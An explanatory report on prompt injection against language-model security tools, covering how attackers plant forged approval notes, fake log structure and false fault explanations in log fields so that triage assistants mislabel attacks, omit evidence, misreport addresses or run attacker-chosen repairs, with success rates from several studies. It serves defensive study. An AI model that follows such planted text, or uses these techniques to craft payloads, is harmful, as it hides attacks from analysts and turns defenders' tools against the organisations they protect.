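# Prompt injection and other weaknesses of language models used in security tools

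## What is prompt injection, and why are security tools exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker writes text, usually called the payload, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator, the organisation that runs it. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, notes that OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks common software weaknesses, puts prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government body that advises British organisations on computer security.

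Security teams now use language models for much of their reading, including sorting alerts, summarising logs, explaining suspicious files and looking for vulnerabilities in code. Most businesses that connect a model to outside text can at least hope that the text was written in good faith, but a security team can't, because it uses the model to read material that attackers leave behind.

### One input, several authors

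A language model works on a single sequence of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The application has to put everything the model should consider into that sequence.

An application that labels security alerts might begin its prompt with a paragraph of instructions from its developers, which explains the task, defines what counts as malicious and asks for one of three labels. When an alert arrives, the application fetches the related log entries and pastes them below the instructions. It may then add a question from the analyst. The model receives all of this as one prompt. The developers wrote the instructions and the analyst wrote the question, but the log entries contain whatever the systems under attack recorded, including text that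 strangers sent to them.

Developers try to keep these parts separate by wrapping the data in tags and telling the model that nothing between the tags is an instruction. The companies that make the models also train them to give the operator's part priority. Both measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the data. The tags are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the input, and no separate mechanism checks whose words produced an answer before the model returns it. David C describes such measures as attempts to impose the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that has neither, since a model only predicts the next token.

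The NCSC post illustrates this with an example from recruitment. A recruiter asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. If the model follows that line, the candidate's instruction helps determine the score.

### Direct and indirect injection

In the earliest cases, the attacker was the user, who typed something that made a chatbot drop its content restrictions or reveal the hidden instructions its operator had given it. This is direct prompt injection, and it mostly affects the user's own session.

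Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that someone other than the user could carry out the attack. Applications had begun to fetch web pages, emails and documents and feed them to models, so an outsider could plant malicious instructions in content a model was likely to fetch and remotely affect other people's systems. They called this indirect prompt injection and showed that it worked against Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on GPT-4, code-completion tools, and applications they had built for the test.

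The delivery routes that Greshake and colleagues listed still cover most of what attackers do. Some payloads sit on a web page or in a code library until a model retrieves them, and others arrive by email. A user may also paste one in without noticing it. A short payload can contain an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and attackers can hide payloads in images or encode them to get past filters. Greshake and colleagues mentioned automated spam detection as one system that might process a hostile email, so security tools were among the listed targets from the start.

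Indirect prompt injection is the kind that matters for security products, because the person typing is an analyst on the operator's side and the hostile text comes in through the data.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

Many security professionals compare prompt injection to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, such as a surname. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database reveal or change its contents. In both attacks, a developer has joined trusted instructions to untrusted text, and the system carries out part of the untrusted text as a command.

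The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Websites prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a query with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database has already processed the commands by the time the surname arrives, so it treats the surname only as data. A language model has no equivalent step that separates commands from data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection completely, as they can SQL injection, and warns that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect such a fix. A filter for known bad phrases, for instance, has to catch endless rewordings of the same request.

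This argument is based on how current models work and doesn't prove anything about every possible design. David C words it as a strong likelihood. The history of SQL injection is some reason to take it seriously. That flaw had a clean solution, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the first descriptions, and it took ten years of break-ins before safer defaults made them rare on websites.

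The NCSC post makes a different comparison, likening a language model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". An operator should therefore judge the risk of giving a model tools by asking what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had those tools directly.

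The SQL comparison also obscures the fact that a payload need not look like an instruction. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied payloads that offer a plausible but false explanation of a fault, together with a harmful repair. A model that accepts the explanation will recommend the repair as part of its normal work. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent this, because the false explanation is data. Preventing it requires working out which data to trust, a problem security staff had long before language models.

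### The tools and who uses them

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team and the systems that watch an organisation for attacks. Hubbard (2026), in *The Augmented Analyst*, divides its work into collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding, and reports that AI is changing every stage. The pressure is worst in triage, where the team decides which alerts deserve attention and which it can close. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that a large organisation receives upwards of 3,000 alerts a day. In many organisations, nearly half go uninvestigated.

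The simplest product for this job is an assistant, a model that only labels, summarises or advises. An agent can also call tools, which lets it run commands, search other systems or change settings. Microsoft sells a Phishing Triage Agent with permission to read the emails that employees report as suspicious, classify the resulting alerts and manage their status. So anyone who can send an employee a suspicious email has a fair chance of writing part of that agent's input. Microsoft's related Security Alert Triage Agent works through phishing, identity and cloud alerts autonomously. Microsoft (2026) announced in March that two of its business licences now include Security Copilot, the product family that contains its security agents, at no extra cost.

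Similar products help keep computer systems running. They read telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about themselves) and work out why something has broken. Pasquini and colleagues describe agents of this type that have direct access to a command line. Some of these agents propose a repair to an engineer, and others carry it out themselves.

Other tools read other kinds of evidence. Forensic agents search a computer's disks, memory and logs after a break-in to reconstruct what happened. File scanners look for malicious code. *In the Wild* (2025), from the security company Check Point, describes models that read a program's decompiled code (machine instructions turned back into something like source code) and sometimes explain the whole program in seconds. In other set-ups, a general-purpose model works with an analyst inside the analysis software, occasionally with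 authority to run commands. Code reviewers comment on proposed changes to a program, which may come from strangers. Penetration-testing agents attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do, and they read whatever pages and error messages the system sends back.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, of 444 people who work in security monitoring. Of these, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of SOC work. The other 43% use them informally. The question covers older machine learning as well as language models, so 79% is best treated as an upper limit for language models. The survey also covers only SOCs, so it does not measure the use of code reviewers or penetration-testing agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance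 Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (2026) reports that, in a separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners, 78% of organisations actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025.

Two points in Crowley's survey are relevant to prompt injection, though the survey was not about it. The largest group of respondents, 38%, use vendors' AI products without customising them, so an attacker who studies one popular product learns about many targets at once. Crowley also worries about "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge", and although that remark was about ordinary mistakes, a verdict manipulated by an attacker will look just as tidy.

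### When the adversary writes the evidence

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, knows and wants. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) define one for assistants that read logs. Their attacker can send traffic over the internet to the defender's public services, but has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter stored logs. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs at some point, but does not know its instructions. Pasquini and colleagues assume even less. Their attacker does not know which model the target runs or whether a human approves its decisions. The attack requires a public interface and at least one piece of telemetry that repeats something a visitor sent, and nearly any website has both.

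For example, suppose an attacker probes a retailer's website for SQL injection by sending its search page a request with a fragment of database code in place of a product name. Any web request can also include a user agent field, where browsers give their name and version. The server doesn't verify this field. The attacker enters a normal browser name there, then adds a sentence that poses as a note from the retailer's security staff and describes the traffic as an approved test.

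The retailer's firewall recognises the database code and blocks the request. Then it records what it blocked:

| Part of the log entry | Who decides what it contains | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The retailer's system | Shortly after two in the morning |
| Source address | The network, though attackers often borrow someone else's machine | A rented server abroad |
| Page and search text | The attacker | The search page and a fragment of database code |
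| User agent | The attacker | A browser name and the forged note |
| Result | The firewall | Blocked, suspected SQL injection |

The entry travels to a central store, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management), where a rule detects the suspected injection and raises an alert. The alert triggers the assistant, which fetches this entry and its neighbours. In the simplest design that Pandey and Bhujang tested, software converts each entry into a string of names and values and pastes it into the prompt. The forged note then appears a few lines below the retailer's genuine instructions, in the same plain text. The label depends on how the model weighs a reassuring sentence against a fragment of database code, and Pandey and Bhujang found that the sentence sometimes outweighs the code.

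A firewall can block a hostile request and still deliver its payload to an AI agent. The security start-up Tenet showed this in August 2026 in a laboratory demonstration with a widely used firewall service. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the service blocked the request and copied it word for word into a log, which an agent later read. Because security logs are meant to record attacks, an attacker can count on the victim to store text planted in one, whereas text planted on a web page has no effect until somebody fetches the page.

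The alert rule also helped the attacker by selecting this entry from perhaps millions of harmless ones and passing it to the model. Attackers can trigger such an alert on purpose. Pasquini and colleagues describe planting a payload and then requesting a non-existent page a hundred times, so that the burst of errors sets off an alarm and starts the agent.

Injected text may also fail to reach the assistant intact, because a logging system may cut a long field short or not pass it on. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a 2026 conference poster from the software company Salesforce, Seymour set out to map which attacker-written fields reach a working SIEM and the agents behind it intact. The attacker in our example also never sees the assistant's answer, so they can't use it to check whether the injection worked.

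Attackers tampered with logs long before prompt injection. In classical log injection, an attacker puts line breaks or other control characters in a field to make a log viewer show an extra line that seems to come from the server, or omit the lines that follow. A forged entry can hide an intrusion or mislead later investigators. The remedy is to encode those characters so that they can't alter the log's layout. Pasquini and colleagues note that this does nothing against their payloads, which are ordinary words in a correctly formatted field.

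The last part of the threat model is the access that security tools have. A triage tool must see sensitive mail and internal records to be of much use, and an agent that responds to attacks must be able to make changes. The usual advice is least privilege, which means giving a tool only the access its task requires, but security tasks often require a lot of access.

### What the attacker can get

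Seymour's abstract groups the results of such attacks into three types, which apply to the other tools as well as SOC agents. The attacker can steer an agent to a wrong conclusion, stop it from reaching any conclusion, or turn its tools against the systems it is supposed to protect.

In our example, a wrong verdict would be the label "harmless" on a real attack or, more subtly, a summary that mentions the blocked request but leaves out what was in it. An attacker can also make ordinary traffic look alarming to keep analysts busy while something else goes on, and Seymour lists decoy investigations among the possible effects. Pandey and Bhujang study only wrong verdicts, and argue that these do harm even when the assistant has no tools, because a false label can delay the response or mislead the human who reads it.

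No verdict means that the analysis stops or never finishes. The payload might make the model decline the task, which is called a refusal, or trigger a guardrail, a filter around the model that blocks certain inputs or outputs. It might also keep the model repeating steps until its time runs out. The damage depends on what the surrounding system does next. If the system passes the unfinished case to a person, the attack causes some delay. If it treats the missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong, it is said to fail open, and the attacker gains as much as from a false "harmless" verdict.

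An attacker can use a payload to make the model run a command, change a setting or send data somewhere, but only if the model works as an agent. In the Tenet demonstration, the agent redirected the victim's web domain to a site the attacker controlled, then reported the original problem as solved. The outcomes can therefore combine, with a wrong verdict concealing the attacker's action.

Greshake and colleagues listed counterparts to all of these in their 2023 list of threats, under manipulated content, availability and intrusion. Each is more serious in a security tool, because the tool's verdict often determines whether a person investigates.

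### Repeated tries

Studies of prompt injection usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal as defined in the study. Even a rate of 10% can leave a tool exposed, because an attacker can send many web requests at almost no cost.

If each of an attacker's *n* tries succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10% per try, ten tries give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and 22 tries give just over 90%. At 1% per try, ten tries give only about 10%, but 230 tries, which a script can send in a few minutes, give about 90%.

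The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real tries rarely are. One reason is that models can be quite repeatable. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and Pandey and Bhujang set it to zero, so the model always picks the most likely one. The same payload in the same context should then give much the same result on the hundredth try as on the first. Success also depends heavily on the payload's wording. In their tests, some types of payload never got attacks classified as harmless, while another did most of the time, so an average across types doesn't describe any of them.

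Suppose a payload has a 10% success rate because it always works against one company in ten and never works against the other nine, whose set-ups differ. Twenty-two tries against a single company chosen at random then have a 10% chance of succeeding, the same as one try. Most of the companies are safe from this payload however often an attacker sends it. But an attacker who doesn't care which company is compromised can send one request to each of a thousand such companies and get about a hundred successes on average, whether or not the tries are independent.

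Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who can learn from failures. SecurityWeek reported that Tenet used one AI agent to devise an attack on another, and each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept. This was a controlled test in which the attacking agent could read the replies, which an outsider writing into a log normally cannot do. However, that outsider may be able to buy the same product or rent the same model and practise on it, so the first attempt the victim sees may follow many failed ones. Such rehearsal is worthwhile because a large share of SOCs run vendors' tools unmodified.

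Each further attempt also raises the attacker's chance of being caught. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and advises operators to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being noticed, 22 attempts would expose the attacker about two times in three. This requires a person or system other than the targeted model to watch for the attempts.

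So 65% and 90% illustrate how quickly a small rate can add up, but they poorly predict what will happen to any particular target. An experiment that lets the attacker adapt is a better measure of the danger than one that repeats a fixed list of payloads.

### Two precedents

Antivirus software has long had trouble with hostile input. To judge a file, a scanner must first take it apart, and the code for this has to handle dozens of complicated formats. Ormandy (2016), a researcher on Google's Project Zero team, which hunts for flaws in widely used software, published a set of holes in the scanning engine used across Symantec and Norton products. A specially built file could make the engine write past the end of the memory set aside for it. This allowed remote code execution, meaning that the attacker could run their own program on the victim's machine, and the program had the highest privileges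 because the scanner did. The engine inspected files as they arrived, so the attacker only had to email the file, and the victim did not have to open anything. Some of the code came from public libraries that Symantec had not updated for at least seven years.

Such flaws still turn up. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026052117* (2026) describes a critical one in Microsoft's malware-scanning engine, reported in May 2026, that allowed remote code execution. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20217* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers another in the file-reading code of the ClamAV scanner, published that July. These flaws resemble prompt injection in that the tool must process whatever an attacker sends and holds high privileges while doing so. They differ in that a programmer can find and correct the faulty line in a file parser.

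The other precedent is closer, because nothing in it was broken in that sense. Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, to score files as malicious or benign. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019) showed that the score depended heavily on pieces of text found inside a file. The researchers took text from a harmless program that the model was biased towards and added it to the end of malicious files, which still ran as before. On a scale from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most benign, one well-known hacking tool went from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

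Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), replied that the technique was not a "universal bypass" and got round one component of the product in certain circumstances. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gave success rates of about 85% as reported from outside and 50% in Cylance's own tests. The centre thought the difference hardly mattered, since an attacker would need little effort either way. It expected the patch to stop the published text and make similar tricks harder to find. However, it judged that the remaining features almost certainly gave attackers enough room to try again, and advised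 vendors to keep older methods such as signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

Skylight Cyber had to reverse-engineer the product to learn which text would influence it. With a language model, an attacker can start with a guess written in plain English. In June 2025, Check Point Research reported the first known attempt at prompt injection in malicious code, which was clumsy and failed against the models the company tested. Check Point noted that after vendors began running suspicious files in sandboxes, which are sealed-off test environments, malware writers came up with hundreds of ways to detect or escape them. The company expects attackers to develop ways around AI scanners too.

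## Can text in a log change what an analyst's assistant reports?

Text in a log can change what an analyst's assistant reports, and several teams have measured how often it does. Their rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes within one study, so a single rate means little without the test conditions. Most of the tests below use assistants without tools, so an attacker gains something only if a person or another program relies on what the model writes.

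### Plain orders and forged notes

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang published the most systematic test. They generated log entries from templates for several kinds of attack, including SQL injection and attempts to log in with stolen passwords, and mixed in harmless entries. Each condition had 200 entries, 120 of them malicious. Software added a payload to one attacker-written field in every malicious entry. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then read the entries one at a time.

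The tests used four classes of payload. A direct override is a command to the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign. Forged authority is a fake note from a senior member of the security team who has supposedly already cleared the traffic. Forged structure copies the layout of the application's prompt so that the log seems to end and a finished verdict to follow. The fourth class is an override with a prefix that makes it look like encoded text. The words after the prefix are plain English, so the results don't cover payloads that are actually encoded.

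The model produced a label, a recommendation and a summary, and each had its own test for whether the injection had succeeded. The label had to be "benign", and the recommendation had to advise doing nothing or discourage escalation. The summary had to accept the injected instruction, leave out the attack, or conclude that the activity was harmless when the log showed otherwise.

Pandey and Bhujang ran every combination under four set-ups. The first simply pasted each entry into the prompt. The second wrapped each field in tags and warned the model that field values were untrusted data. The third added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags and the warning but replaced the filter with a fixed set of permitted answers. The disguised overrides scored 0% throughout, and the other three classes scored as follows:

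| Task and payload | No defence | Tags and warning | Tags, warning and phrase filter | Tags, warning and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label, forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary, forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
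| Recommendation, direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation, forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The direct override, the best-known form of prompt injection, never made the real model produce a false label. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, which they built from the results of earlier studies, had predicted a 92% success rate. They think the attack failed because model makers train specifically against its familiar wording. A security team that tests a product only with that wording may therefore conclude that the product is safe when a forged note would work.

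Forged authority works differently. The fragment of attack code is still in the entry, and Pandey and Bhujang argue that the model notices it, but that the supposed approval changes how much weight the model gives it. Tags and a warning helped a lot here, but the rate rose again, from 15% to 33%, when the application also restricted the answers. Their explanation is that the restriction applies only after the model has read the forged note, and that a narrow choice of labels lets the note shift more decisions towards "benign". They didn't test this explanation separately.

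Averaged over all tasks and payloads, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. Those averages include payloads that never work, which a competent attacker would drop. With the best payload for each task, an attacker facing fixed answers succeeds with 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. Against the phrase filter, the figures are 22%, 35% and 21%, so fixed answers have the best average but are not clearly the best defence against an attacker who knows which payloads work.

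All of these numbers warrant some caution. The sampling error on the larger rates is about seven to nine percentage points either way, and the logs are synthetic. The results table has no run without payloads, although the disguised overrides are a rough substitute because the model recognised the attacks in those entries despite the odd extra text. The main limitation is that the model tested, GPT-4o mini, was small and cheap when it came out and is old by late 2026.

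### How a summary fails without the word "benign"

The same forged structure that produced a false label 17% of the time spoiled 96% of the undefended summaries. Pandey and Bhujang counted none of those summaries as giving an explicit benign label.

The two tasks ask for different things. To label an entry, the model makes one decision with the attack code in view. To summarise it, the model has to decide what deserves a mention and how strongly to put it, and a payload can influence any of those choices. Text that imitates the end of the log followed by a verdict also hands the model a ready-made conclusion, which it can repeat in place of its own. In most of the failures the model left out the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act. Faced with one entry that contained an obvious SQL injection, it reported routine application traffic. (That particular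 summary did go on to say that the entry had been classified as benign, which fits awkwardly with a count of zero, so the line between the two measures may be blurrier than the table implies.)

A monitoring system that searches summaries for false "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these failures. An analyst would also have trouble catching them, because the only way to notice a missing fact is to read the original log, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

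A summary can also mention the attack but get a crucial detail wrong. SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, showed this in 2025 in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*. In the first demonstration, the tester put instructions in the user agent field of a web request, telling the model to replace the sender's network address with a different one and not to mention the change. The summary gave the wrong address but otherwise described the request normally. The same trick worked when the tester put the text in the requested page's address, and again, with a different model, when the tester entered it as the user name in a failed login over SSH, a common way to control a computer remotely. An analyst who relied on any of these summaries would investigate, or block, the wrong machine.

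These are single successes with unnamed models, under a prompt that described the assistant's job but did not warn about hostile text. They show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Software could catch a wrong address by comparing the summary with the log, where the true address is in a fixed place, but no check this simple will find an attack that the summary omits.

*The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) recounts a demonstration in which Sygnia, an incident-response company, hid instructions to a model in the comments of an attack script. The script was written in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, and it fetched Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. The comments asked for a summary that ignored the obvious signs of Mimikatz. Comments have no effect on what a script does, but a log that records the script's text includes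 them, so an attacker can write as much there as they want. Sygnia wrote that the task was a test exercise and that the analyst would see the raw log as well as the summary. This gave the model a reason to treat the omission as harmless, and its summary left the evidence out.

### Why the rates differ so much

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average attack success rate, 83.4% across three production models, with a maximum of 88.2%. The tests used the team's LogInject benchmark, released in July, in which 2,569 of the 12,847 log entries carry payloads. The attacks aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the output.

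Karanjai and colleagues also split payloads across several log entries. A filter that checks each entry separately gets only harmless-looking fragments, but the model processes the entries together and can join the fragments. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time, so splitting the payload lowered the success rate only slightly. Combining input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks cut successful attacks by about 90%, to a success rate of 8.4%.

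At the other end, Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports an average of 16.1%, or 362 successes in 2,250 runs. The attacker in that study wanted a summary to direct the reader to the attacker's own email address as the place to report an incident. The payload sat in the user agent field of a web request. Software searched a collection of logs for excerpts relevant to the analyst's question and passed only those to the model. The researchers varied the number of logs and the way they planted the payload, and tried each combination on five small open models:

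| Logs in the collection | One payload | Repeated payloads | One payload disguised as a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (search never found it) |
| 100 | 0% (search never found it) | 1.2% | 0% |

Two of the nine conditions account for 290 of the 362 successes. In two others, the model never received the payload, so their zero success counts are not evidence that it resisted. With 50 logs and one payload, the search found the payload every time but the model ignored it, perhaps because more genuine material surrounded it. Repeating the payload in a small collection made it less effective, possibly because the repetition looked like noise.

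The search found the disguised payload in every run with 100 logs and in none with 50. This suggests that the runs within a condition reused the same logs. If so, each condition's result describes one particular collection and is weaker evidence about logs in general than the number of runs implies.

Even so, the 60% figure in the top row is a better guide than the 16.1% average when an assistant reads only a few log entries. Small collections are normal in a quiet network or a small company. An analyst also gets one after narrowing a search to a few suspicious events, and an assistant that starts from an alert often reads just that entry and its neighbours.

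The studies' results differ partly because they score attacks differently. Emerging Evaluations Project prints a summary that correctly reports a serious anomaly but then tells the reader to contact the attacker. The study counts this as a success for the attacker, even though the summary doesn't hide the attack. A summary that left out both the attack and the attacker's address would not have counted as a success in that study, but Pandey and Bhujang would have counted it. The 16.1% and 96% figures therefore measure different failures, and LogInject's 83.4% combines results for four goals of its own.

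The prompt also affects what the assistant reports. The assistant in *The blind sentinel* had no instruction to distrust the logs. Much smaller changes than adding that instruction can have a large effect. In tests of a forensic agent, Nakajima found that one model's failure rate went from 0% to 100% when the analyst replaced a detailed request for a fixed format with a short, informal one.

Models also differ in how often they follow the payload. Averaged over the nine conditions, Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 26.4% of runs and Phi-3 Mini in 2.4%. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model just because it has the lowest rate, since it may resist payloads because it is bad at following any instructions, including the analyst's. Poor instruction-following doesn't explain the resistance of the strongest models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models poisoned cloud logs and the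 ability to run commands. Llama 3.3 70B ran the attacker's command 86.2% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model, never did.

### From a web request to the analyst's screen

In most of these experiments, researchers paste a log entry straight into a prompt without passing it through a real company's logging software. Pandey and Bhujang acknowledge that such software could help or hinder an attack.

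*Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a flaw in the assistant that Google offers its cloud customers for explaining their logs. Tenable's researchers sent a web request to their own test service with a payload in the user agent field. When someone playing the victim asked the assistant about the log, the summary contained a link to a phishing page, built to steal the victim's password.

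Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) explains how the injected text escaped its log field. The log entry was a structured record with bracketed parts. The payload began with the closing brackets, so the rest of it appeared to come after the record. Pandey and Bhujang's tests used the same kind of forged structure, but this attack used it on a commercial product. The attacker needed no account with the victim, only a service that accepted requests from the internet. The victim could trigger the attack by pressing a button to explain the entry or by asking an ordinary question, such as what had run most recently. The screen showed a shortened version of what the model had read, so the payload was hidden unless the victim expanded it.

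Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a reward, and said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. The fix was to stop turning text into clickable links in log summaries. That makes a phishing link less convincing and harder to follow by accident, but it changes only how the summary is displayed. It doesn't address attacks that make the summary leave something out, because those don't need a link.

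Whether other products are exposed depends partly on which log fields keep the attacker's text intact. Seymour mapped those fields in a working system and tested whether text in each one changed what the agents did.

The third SpiderLabs demonstration shows that a log field can hold more text than expected. When someone fails to log in to a Windows computer, the system records the user name and domain name they typed. The documentation that the SpiderLabs tester consulted limited user names to 20 characters. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, the tester entered 120 characters in each field and found all 240 in the log. The tester told Microsoft before publishing, and Microsoft decided that this did not need immediate attention.

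A failed login was enough to deliver the payload, so the tester needed access to the login service but no valid password. The user name field contained an instruction to change the name and address of the computer behind the attempt, and the domain name field contained an instruction not to mention the changes. The resulting summary listed an unrelated payroll computer as the source. It also included advice to look up the false address for signs of malicious activity, which would have taken up the analyst's time while the real attack continued elsewhere.

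### Current models and believable excuses

The models in most of these studies are small, old or unnamed. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested two recent Google models in November 2026, the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the more capable Gemini 4. The tests used a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Conventional software combined weak warning signs into alerts, and the model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. The model was instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. The system closed any alert that the model judged benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

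Canale first added fixed strings to the attacker-written fields, such as orders to ignore previous instructions or to classify the event as benign, and compared the same cases with and without them. Flash-lite closed one attack because of the added text and Gemini 4 closed none, so on this evidence this crude form of injection barely works on current models.

The second test used an adaptive attack. Another language model wrote text for fields that an attacker could plausibly control, such as a program's command line or the reason given for a change. After each attempt, it received only the triage model's verdict and then tried again. Canale left out cases that the triage model closed without any payload. Of the rest, the attacking model got flash-lite to close 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases on the first attempt, and three more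 attempts did not raise that figure.

If the attempts had been independent, a 22% chance of success per try would have given about 86% after eight tries, and a 17% chance about 53% after four. Both results were well below these figures. The attacker seems able to explain away some alerts easily and others not at all, at least within a few tries. However, the Gemini 4 test covered only 24 cases, and four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 36%.

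The payloads that worked contained no instructions. One described a debugging tool as approved by the company's engineers for an urgent repair, another looked like a routine health check, and a third cited a ticket number as justification. Like the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues studied, these excuses are data, so the warning to treat fields as data doesn't help. Looking up the ticket in the company's own records would help, provided the attacker can't write to those as well.

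In Canale's two-day simulation with no hostile text, conventional software detected 39 attacks, but Gemini 4 then closed every alert for 12 of them, and flash-lite did so for 17. The models also cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three. In the adaptive test, Gemini 4 closed four attacks on its own and another four because of the attacker's stories, so injected text roughly doubled the number it missed. A study that doesn't measure a model's ordinary mistakes can easily count them as effects of injected text.

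Reading the assistant's reasoning may not expose either kind of error. For *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson built a triage agent at Microsoft and changed only one piece of evidence in each trial. One attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the explanation remained coherent, so that "the failure reads exactly like good work." Wilson recommends that security teams monitor silent closures before noisy escalations. When an assistant wrongly escalates a harmless alert, an analyst reviews it and finds the mistake, but no one may ever see an alert that it wrongly closes.

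## What can an attacker gain when the assistant can also act?

An attacker who misleads an agent may gain the use of its tools without waiting for anyone to act on a wrong answer. In laboratory tests, agents that read logs and error reports have recommended software from an attacker's server, run commands found in a log, and sent out cloud account passwords. How often this happens depends on the model, the payload and the operator's instructions, and the rates again range from 0% to 100%.

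### A false fault with a ready-made repair

The program AIOpsDoom fully automates such an attack. Pasquini and colleagues presented it at USENIX Security 2026 and aimed it at agents that keep computer systems running. These agents work much like SOC agents. An alert starts the agent, which queries logs, metrics and traces over several rounds and then submits a diagnosis and a repair. The team expects the attack to work on SOC agents too, but didn't test it on any.

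The attacker first scans the target's public website to find out what software it runs. A crawler then lists the pages and forms that accept input, such as a login box or a shopping basket. The attacker can't see which inputs the application logs, so AIOpsDoom puts the payload in as many as it can, including technical fields that a browser normally fills in. It also requests pages that don't exist.

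These requests are most useful to the attacker when they fail, because developers usually log an error together with the input that caused it. On the social network the team used as a test target, trying to follow a nonexistent user creates a log entry containing the name entered, so an attacker can get the payload into the log by entering it as the name. In one run, 120 requests left 29 entries containing the payload.

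The same failed requests set off the alert that starts the agent. In the main tests, the alert went off when there were more than 100 errors in a minute.

In the team's worked example, the attacker used the payload to blame the errors on an outdated web server and recommend an upgrade from a software repository the attacker controlled. An agent running on GPT-4o checked network and memory figures first, then opened the web server's log and found the payload. It accepted the false explanation and submitted the attacker's repair as its own recommendation. Anyone who followed that advice would have installed whatever the attacker had put in the repository.

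The agent made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up the exact version of the web server, which the payload hadn't mentioned, and naming it as the one that needed replacing. An engineer reviewing the report would have seen a correct version number next to a cause the attacker had invented.

Pasquini and colleagues call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that counts as success without doing the intended work. Here the attacker plants the shortcut, an answer that looks like a finished diagnosis. The agent is still pursuing its task of finding a cause and a repair.

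The team tested 36 set-ups, combining three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. One repair added the attacker's software repository, another downgraded a service to a version with known vulnerabilities, and the third weakened a security setting. The team ran each set-up five times, and the agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials.

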